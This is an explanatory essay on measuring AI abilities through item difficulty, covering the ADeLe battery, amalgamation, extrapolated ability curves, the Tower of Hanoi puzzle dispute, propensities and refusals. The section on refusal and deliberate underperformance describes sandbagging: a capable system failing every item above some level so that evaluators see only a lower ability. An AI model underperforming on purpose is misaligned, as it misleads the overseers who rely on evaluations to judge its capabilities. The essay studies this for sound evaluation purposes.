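An AUROC of 0.75 means that a quarter of the pairs are in the wrong order. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues report that most of the drop in AUROC on new benchmarks came from the reasoning models, which fell by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. They attribute this to a shortage of very difficult items, which leaves few failures by the strongest models to learn from. This matters because today's leading models are much stronger than any tested.

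Some of the predictive power comes from factors other than the abilities the battery is meant to measure. Zhou and colleagues got fairly good predictions from atypicality, volume and unguessability alone. Using only six of the 19 ratings, including unguessability, lowered AUROC by just 0.01 to 0.03 on average.

The predictions are good evidence that the ratings contain useful information about difficulty. They are weaker evidence for the ability scores, because the random forest predicts directly from the ratings, without using the areas under the curves or requiring success to fall as a demand rises.

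### Many easy steps

Asking for ten simple additions and requiring every answer to be correct makes an item harder than a single addition, without making the arithmetic more advanced. Zhou and colleagues call this *amalgamation* and say that makers of difficult benchmarks often resort to it.

The arithmetic is simple if errors are independent. For a model that gets each addition right 99% of the time:

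| Additions in the item | Chance of getting all of them right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 200 | 13% |

If an evaluator scored only items with 200 additions, the model would seem unable to add. Zhou and colleagues conclude that amalgamation leads people to underestimate abilities. In ADeLe, the extra length raises the volume rating but not the quantitative rating. An item with 200 additions might have a volume of 3 and a quantitative demand of 1, so the selection would exclude it when measuring quantitative ability. But this works only when the volume rating is higher. If both ratings are 3, the item stays in, and careless slips over a long calculation count against the model's quantitative ability.

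The same effect applies to METR's time horizons. METR excludes tasks that are only bundles of short ones, but a long software task still offers many chances to make a mistake. Under Ord's constant failure rate, success declines with length exactly as it does in the table. Halving the error rate to 0.5% per addition would move the 50% point from 69 additions to 138, which looks like a doubling of the model's horizon although each step is as easy as before.

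I think volume is worth keeping as a separate dimension. Someone who wants 200 invoices added up needs a model that can do it without a mistake. Measuring volume separately lets them see whether a model fails because the work is long or because it is advanced, which a single scale of difficulty can't show.

### Abilities above the top level

The battery has very few good items at level 5 or above, and the best models still solved many of them. Their curves were therefore still above 50% at the end of the scale, and several ability scores exceed 5. These scores come from extending the fitted curves beyond the data, and they depend partly on the artificial point at level 20.

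How much this matters depends on the slope. Take an invented model with success rates of 85%, 80%, 78%, 75% and 70% at levels 1 to 5. A least-squares fit with Zhou and colleagues' weights gives these abilities:

| Artificial point | Ability |
|---|---|
| None | 9.9 |
| Failure at level 20 | 7.6 |
| Failure at level 10 | 5.5 |

The model's answers are the same in each row. For a model whose success had dropped to 10% at level 5, all three methods would give nearly the same ability. Values such as Llama-3.1-405B's 4.3 in natural science therefore depend much less on the choice of method than a 7 or an 8 does.

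Some assumption about the far end of the scale is necessary because a flat curve could otherwise produce an enormous area. Zhou and colleagues consider failure at level 20 plausible given what the levels mean. By their rule of thumb, one person in 10^19 could solve such an item, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived. But the assumption is still a guess about difficulties that nobody has tested, and it gets half the weight in the fit.

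The label 5+ can also cause the opposite error, an ability estimate that is too low. An item that belongs at level 7 enters the fit at level 5, so if a strong model fails it, the curve drops too early. More items at level 5 wouldn't solve this. The rubrics need separate descriptions for levels 6, 7 and beyond, and Zhou and colleagues plan to extend them without changing the existing levels.

### Whether the levels are evenly spaced

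An area is only meaningful if a step from 1 to 2 is as large as a step from 4 to 5, but the raters just choose one of six descriptions. Suppose the step from 4 to 5 is twice as long as the others. On a scale corrected for this, a model with a 50% point of 3.8 stays there, and one with 4.8 moves to 5.6, so the gap between them grows from 1.0 to 1.8.

The rule that each level is ten times rarer among people is sensible and gives the steps a common meaning, but it would be more convincing if somebody had measured the rarity. Zhou and colleagues also cite research suggesting that analysts can often treat a scale of five or more ordered levels as if it were numerical, but that is a statistical convenience and can't show that the steps are equal.

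The ADeLe paper also calls its scales ratio scales, like length or weight, so that level 6 is twice the demand of level 3. It explains this as the log odds of success halving when the demand doubles. The paper's own logistic curves don't have that property. For a model with an ability of 4.3 and a slope of 1, the log odds are 2.3 at level 2 and 0.3 at level 4, but halving would give 1.15. The success rate at level 4 is therefore 57% instead of 76%. At level 4.3 the log odds are 0, so under the halving rule the model would still have a 50% chance of success at level 8.6. It seems safer to read the abilities as positions on a scale and to avoid saying that one model has twice the ability of another.

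The success of the predictions doesn't show that the levels are evenly spaced. A random forest only uses whether a rating is above or below a cut-off, so it would predict equally well if the levels were numbered 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50.

### Twenty-one models over time

The profiles first covered 15 models. Researchers have since extended them to 21 and plotted the abilities against the models' release dates. The best ability so far has passed level 5 on every group of dimensions, and it rises in roughly a straight line on nearly all of them, with attention and scanning the possible exception. Volume is based on the logarithm of working time, so a straight line there means that the length of task models can handle is growing exponentially. METR also found exponential growth, using a different method.

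The comparison also includes a human reference point, based on 183 questions from an international test of 13- and 14-year-olds. Wherever models could be compared with pupils, the models overtook a pupil at about the 80th percentile between mid-2023 and mid-2024.

These trends are less reliable for recent models than for earlier ones, because every value above 5 relies on the extended curve. The data also leave out Anthropic's Claude models, and including them could only raise the frontier. The data cover only text questions answered without tools, and a model that works as an agent may need abilities that no rubric describes yet.

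The project plans to add more rubrics. Its website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, presents the battery as the work of a collaborative community, and Zhou and colleagues expect others to contribute rubrics for images, robotics and agents. In the summary *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a co-author is especially hopeful about an extension to propensities, meaning what a system tends to do. New rubrics would leave the existing ratings unchanged, but they could change the measured abilities. An item that now counts towards logic at level 3 would drop out of that measurement if it scored 4 on a new rubric.

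## When success does not fall as difficulty rises

A system's 50% point measures its ability only if the system mostly succeeds on easier items and mostly fails on harder ones. AI systems don't always behave that way. Some fail questions that almost anyone can answer, and some solve a long puzzle but not a much shorter one. On other questions, a system does best with a moderate amount of some tendency, such as caution.

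### Errors on easy questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 language models on five kinds of task, each with its own difficulty function. Ten models came from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open project of the scientific community.

| Task | Difficulty function |
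|---|---|
| Adding numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagrams of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Naming the largest city within some distance of another | How little known the city is |
| Science questions, from basic to graduate level | People's judgement |
| Transforming a text, such as rescheduling an agenda | Amount of text and of change |

They then used a survey to convert all five measures to one scale from 0 to 100, based on respondents' estimates of the percentage of people likely to fail.

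For nearly every model and task, success fell as difficulty rose. But the models also failed on some of the easiest items. A model could add 50-digit numbers correctly and then get 3913 + 92 wrong. No LLaMA model reached 60% success at the lowest level of difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on items of medium or high difficulty. GPT-4 avoided failures on easy items only in science questions, which it answered almost perfectly from low to medium difficulty.

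The curves in this study do fall, so the damage to Thurstone's definition is limited. The trouble is that they start well below 1. A small change to the logistic formula describes this, with d as the highest success rate the system reaches on any item, however easy:

P = d / (1 + e^(−a(θ − h)))

For a system with θ = 5 and a slope of 1, careless errors have this effect:

| Highest success rate d | 50% point | Area |
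|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.45 | none | 2.3 |

The steepest part of the curve stays at difficulty 5 in every row, but both measures of ability drop. If the system makes enough errors on easy items, it has no 50% point. An evaluator therefore can't tell from one number alone whether a system fails on easy items or is weaker but reliable.

### How well human difficulty predicts newer models' failures

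The 2024 study left out models that reason at length before answering. Those models make fewer mistakes on easy items, but they still make some. In *The Shared Word*, Van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote Dutch puzzles with three clues to a single word. *Advocaat*, for example, means both a lawyer and an egg liqueur, and is the surname of a football coach. Three native speakers attempted each of 200 puzzles, so the number who solved a puzzle roughly measures its difficulty.

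| People who solved the puzzle | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 55.8% | 78.1% | 95.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 41.5% | 62.6% | 93.4% |
| 1 of 3 | 33.3% | 45.4% | 90.4% |
| None | 21.3% | 31.8% | 72.5% |

All three models did worse on puzzles that fewer volunteers solved. These figures imply that about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures at its highest reasoning setting were on the 43 puzzles that no volunteer solved, and about an eighth were on the 57 that all three solved. Its success rate stayed above 50% at every level of difficulty, so a scale built from three people's answers doesn't reach the difficulty at which the model would succeed half the time. The scale is also coarse, because even if half of all Dutch speakers could solve a puzzle, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three volunteers failed it.

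Questions' difficulty for humans predicted their difficulty for models much less well in a study of school and professional examinations. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models questions that students had already answered. They used a Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for the models, then compared this with how hard it was for the students.

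| Test | Correlation | Hardest third, solved by over 90% of models | Easiest third, failed by most models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The last two columns give shares of the questions that students found hardest and easiest. The low correlations come mostly from hard questions that nearly every model solves. On the medical examination, 75.6% of all the questions were solved by over 90% of models, which leaves little variation in difficulty for a correlation to detect. There were hardly any questions easy for students that most models failed, but this measure would miss an easy question that only a few models failed.

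Results on other kinds of task vary widely. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between people's accuracy and the models' accuracy on 160 problems about finding the likeliest explanation. People averaged 84.6% on problems that at least three-quarters of the models got right, and 48.7% on those that at least three-quarters got wrong. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), which used deliberately confusing computer code, found correlations of 0.30 to 0.47 for small reasoning models and near zero for models tuned for coding or for following instructions. On *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic grammar and vocabulary, the models' median accuracy was 58% on questions that people rated easy, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones, so it didn't fall steadily.

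The way items are selected can also make a curve look strange. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) compared people with a video model, V-JEPA2, at judging what would happen in clips of moving objects. The difficulty of clips for people correlated at 0.38 with their difficulty for the model. On the clips that most people got wrong, people scored 30.7% and the model 50.4%. The model's score is close to guessing, and guessing beats people on any set of clips chosen because most people got them wrong, so the gap doesn't show that the model is better at hard physics.

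The clearest failures on easy items are visual. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 problems in 17 kinds of task, such as counting the connected shapes in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, although it does very well on reasoning and coding. All of these items would rank near the bottom of a human scale of difficulty, and a model with high ability on that scale should hardly ever fail them.

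Word puzzles can show the same pattern. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used puzzles that require finding words that fit rules about letters. The word "loll" was an answer in three of them. People found it 83.4% of the time, while the models found it 1.7% of the time.

How hard people find a task is thus a useful guide to a model's success within some kinds of task, but a poor one across different kinds. People see well and read letter by letter without effort, so a scale based on what they find hard gives almost no weight to these abilities, which a language model may lack. Rating each demand separately, as the ADeLe battery does, would help only if someone writes a rubric for the missing ability.

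### The dispute over puzzle size

Puzzles offer a way to raise difficulty without asking people. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave four puzzles to reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek and made the puzzles steadily larger:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
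- In Checker Jumping, two groups of checkers swap sides along a line. With n checkers on each side this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Every reasoning model's accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then dropped to nearly zero at a size that depended on the model. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their token limit. When Shojaee and colleagues included the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the instructions, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size.

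Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he credits mostly to the AI model Claude Opus, that faults in the experiment explain much of the collapse. One clear fault is that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that N pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three with the larger groups, which makes six or more pairs impossible. Removing the impossible puzzles shortens the curve but doesn't explain the early failures, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which can be done in 11 moves.

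Lawsen also pointed to the length of the answers. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves for 12 discs needs about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit of 64,000, while 13 discs would need 82,000. The models began to fail at around eight discs, where the list needs only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit can't explain those failures. Lawsen argues that models end their answers early to keep them short, and he quotes one output in which a model wrote that it would stop for that reason. This may explain some of the failures, but we can't tell how many from one output.

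The estimate also depends on the format of the answer. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) puts the largest puzzle that fits in 64,000 tokens at seven or eight discs, because it assumes that the model rewrites the whole sequence at every step. Lawsen initially made a similar assumption but dropped it when readers objected that models don't do this.

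In his most interesting test, Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs. Four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen says he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The result makes it hard to claim that the models don't know how the puzzle works, but it doesn't show that they could carry out the 32,767 moves themselves.

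### What discs and moves measure

Writing the program and listing the moves correspond to two ways of computing difficulty described in the section on the C-test. If difficulty is the length of the shortest solution, Tower of Hanoi is about equally hard at every size, because the same short program solves every size. If difficulty also includes the logarithm of the running time, each disc adds about one unit, since log₂(2ⁿ − 1) is almost n. The number of discs is then a reasonable scale for a solver that has to write out every move.

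On that scale, though, even a very ordinary pattern of errors looks like a collapse. Suppose a solver has the same small chance of a mistake on every move:

| Discs | Moves | Success with 0.1% errors per move | Success with 0.01% errors per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |

The first solver succeeds half the time at about 690 moves, or 9.4 discs. A solver that makes a tenth as many errors succeeds half the time at about 6,900 moves, but that is only 12.8 discs. Success drops sharply when plotted against discs but declines smoothly when plotted against moves, with no sudden change at any size.

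Real models don't completely fit the assumption that the chance of a mistake is the same on every move. If it were, the first mistake would come equally late on average with 10 discs as with 12. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with 10 discs, and within 50 moves with 12. The larger puzzle seems to have made the model's early moves worse, which supports Shojaee and colleagues.

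The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty across different puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Lawsen attributes such gaps to the work needed to find each move. In Tower of Hanoi a simple rule gives the next move, while in Blocks World there are many possible moves at each step. The Blocks World instructions also asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a valid one, even though the scoring program accepted any valid solution.

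Shojaee and colleagues suggest instead that River Crossing puzzles with more pairs are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples in training. They too warn against using size to compare difficulty between puzzles, and they use it only to track a model's performance within one puzzle. Even within one puzzle, a larger size isn't always harder. In their River Crossing puzzles, the boat has two seats for up to three pairs but three seats from four pairs on, so four pairs needn't be harder than three.

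*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the approach to nine families of puzzles and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking. It argues that errors compound quickly because each extra disc doubles the number of moves. If that is right, newer models should fail at puzzles only a few discs larger, even when they make far fewer errors. Finding a limit doesn't settle the dispute, because any solver that sometimes makes mistakes has one.

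### Tendencies that help only in moderation

In the ordinary logistic formula, more ability never lowers the chance of success. But a system can fail by having too much of some traits, as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A very cautious system wrongly takes the certain $10, and a reckless one wrongly goes for the $500.

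They call such tendencies *propensities*, and they give each item a band of suitable values in place of a single difficulty. On their scale for risk aversion, the band for this item runs from −3 to 1. The probability of success is the product of a rising logistic curve and a falling one:

P = A × 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − l))) × 1/(1 + e^(−a(u − θ)))

Here θ is the system's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band, and a is the slope. The first fraction is small when the system has too little of the tendency, and the second when it has too much. The constant A makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. Without it, a system in the middle of this band would succeed only 78% of the time with a slope of 1. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also make the slope steeper for narrower bands, to keep the probability near one half at both limits. For this item, their rule raises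 a slope of 1 to about 1.65, which gives:

| Risk aversion θ | −5 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 4% | 54% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 54% | 4% |

The ordinary ability curve is the special case in which θ can never be too high. As the upper limit u grows without bound, e^(−a(u − θ)) shrinks to 0, so the second fraction becomes 1. The correction to the slope disappears, and A also becomes 1. This leaves 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − l))), the formula from the first section with l as the item's difficulty.

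With an upper limit, no single ordering of the items from easy to hard fits every system. For example, a system with a propensity of 0 might attempt five items whose bands are two units wide and centred at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. With a slope of 1 before the correction, its success rates are 7%, 57%, 100%, 57% and 7%. A system with a propensity of 2 would do best on the last item, which the first system nearly always fails. The first system's success rate also crosses 50% twice, and neither crossing can be read as its ability. The researcher therefore looks for the value of θ that makes the observed successes and failures most likely.

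To test this, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 250 three-option questions for each of four propensities: preferring red or blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge. They kept the questions easy so that a lack of ability wouldn't hide the propensity. GPT-4.1 used rubrics to assign each question its band. The twelve models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and ten from the Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and distilled DeepSeek-R1 families.

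Each model answered under seven instructions, ranging from a strong bias one way to a strong bias the other, and also with no such instruction. For most combinations of model and propensity, the measured value had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructed bias. On introversion, however, the correlation was 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.12 for Nemotron.

The models also differed without steering. Llama 3.2 had a risk aversion of −2.79, which is close to reckless, and Llama 3.3 had 0.78. On the $30 question, the formula with a starting slope of 1 gives both a success rate of 63%. Llama 3.2 would fail by taking too much risk and Llama 3.3 by taking too little, so advice to be more careful would help Llama 3.2 but harm Llama 3.3.

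The evidence on new tasks is more modest. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained predictors of success on six existing benchmarks not designed around a propensity. They compared predictors that used only ADeLe's ratings with predictors that also used ratings for three propensities. When they held a whole benchmark out of training, adding the propensity ratings raised AUROC by 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of the 12 models. When the predictors had already seen questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance. As with ADeLe's own predictors, the gain is better evidence for the ratings than for the formula. Propensities may matter little in exam questions, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect them to matter more in long tasks and social settings.

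### Refusal and deliberate underperformance

A system can also fail because it declines to answer or doesn't try. If a system refuses a share r of the items at every level of difficulty, its success rate is (1 − r) times what it would otherwise have been. For a system with an ability of 4 and a slope of 1, refusing 30% of the items lowers the 50% point to 3.1 and the area to 2.8, even though the system is still able to solve the same problems.

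Zhou and colleagues sorted every response from a series of GPT models as correct, wrong or avoidant, a category that includes refusals and text that isn't an answer. From the oldest GPT-3 models to GPT-4, avoidance almost disappeared, and wrong answers replaced much of it. Comparing old and new models by their correct answers therefore mixes ability with how often they answer. A model that answers half the questions and gets 80% of those right scores 40%, but it might have scored as much as 90% if it had answered the rest.

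The wording of a question can hide ability too. Zhou and colleagues used 15 phrasings for each task and found that some older models, such as GPT-3 davinci, could solve certain easy items only with a carefully chosen phrasing.

Steady refusal shows in the curve, which stays low even on easy items, but deliberate underperformance may not. Suppose a system with an ability of 6 intentionally fails every item above difficulty 4. Its curve is then a clean step at 4, exactly like that of an honest system with an ability of 4, so the apparent ability is only a lower limit on the real one.

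Refusals are hard to reconcile with Thurstone's claim that motivation affects a person's speed but not their limit. A system that refuses a question will still refuse it with ten times the computing budget, so more time doesn't restore its score. The claim can still hold if ability is defined as what the system would do if it tried. But the evaluator then needs a way to make it try, which the definition doesn't provide.

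Asking a model to do badly has had little effect in at least one setting. Li and colleagues told models to answer as weak students would, and accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 went from 92.4% to 91.4% on SAT mathematics, and GPT-4.1 improved slightly on the medical questions. This suggests that models are poor at acting like weak students without examples to copy. It offers little reassurance about a system that has learned to hold back, because such a system would also have learned which questions to fail.

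### When to blame the difficulty function

Defenders of the difficulty-based definition can reasonably reply that in many of these cases the difficulty scale may be wrong for the system being tested, as it arguably was for the letter-series program with the saw-shaped curve. By the same reasoning, a River Crossing puzzle may be harder than a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with three times as many moves, and counting shapes may be harder for a language model than a medical examination.

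*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives this reply some support. It estimates the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the results of more than 4,000 models on each. These estimates had little relation to human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or number of reasoning steps. Among the mathematics benchmarks, the number of steps correlated with the estimated difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K and −0.08 on MATH. So models' success could easily fail to fall as difficulty rises on a human measure, even if it falls steadily as the difficulty estimated from model results rises.

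But the reply becomes circular if the results being explained also decide what counts as difficult. If a system solves four items out of ten, we can call those four easy and the other six hard, and its curve becomes a perfect step. We could do this for any system and any set of answers, so no result could count against the claim that success falls with difficulty. Every system that solves four items would also get the same ability, so ability would be equivalent to the score.

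Difficulty estimated from a whole group of systems is partly open to this objection. The most difficult items are the ones that the fewest systems solved, so the group's average success has to fall as difficulty rises. Kordi and colleagues therefore tested models from the Qwen3 family, which had not been used to estimate difficulty. The Qwen3 models' accuracy fell steadily across ten levels of difficulty. The method did not guarantee this result, so it isn't circular. The test was still fairly easy to pass, because Qwen3 resembles many of the models in the original group and probably shares their weaknesses.

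The defence is sound when researchers fix the new difficulty function first, then use it to predict results that played no part in choosing it. The explanation that River Crossing is hard because it is rare on the web can be tested this way. Researchers could invent several puzzles that are equally rare but need different amounts of search, or train a model on more River Crossing examples and see whether it can then handle larger groups before failing. If rarity explains none of the results, they should reject the explanation. If they instead looked for another hidden source of difficulty after each failure, the theory would no longer make testable predictions.

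Changing the difficulty scale also changes what is being measured. Zhou and colleagues deliberately used human expectations of difficulty, because people decide which tasks to give a model by how hard the tasks look. For those users, an error on a sum that looks easy is still a failure of the model, even if the sum ranks as hard on another scale.
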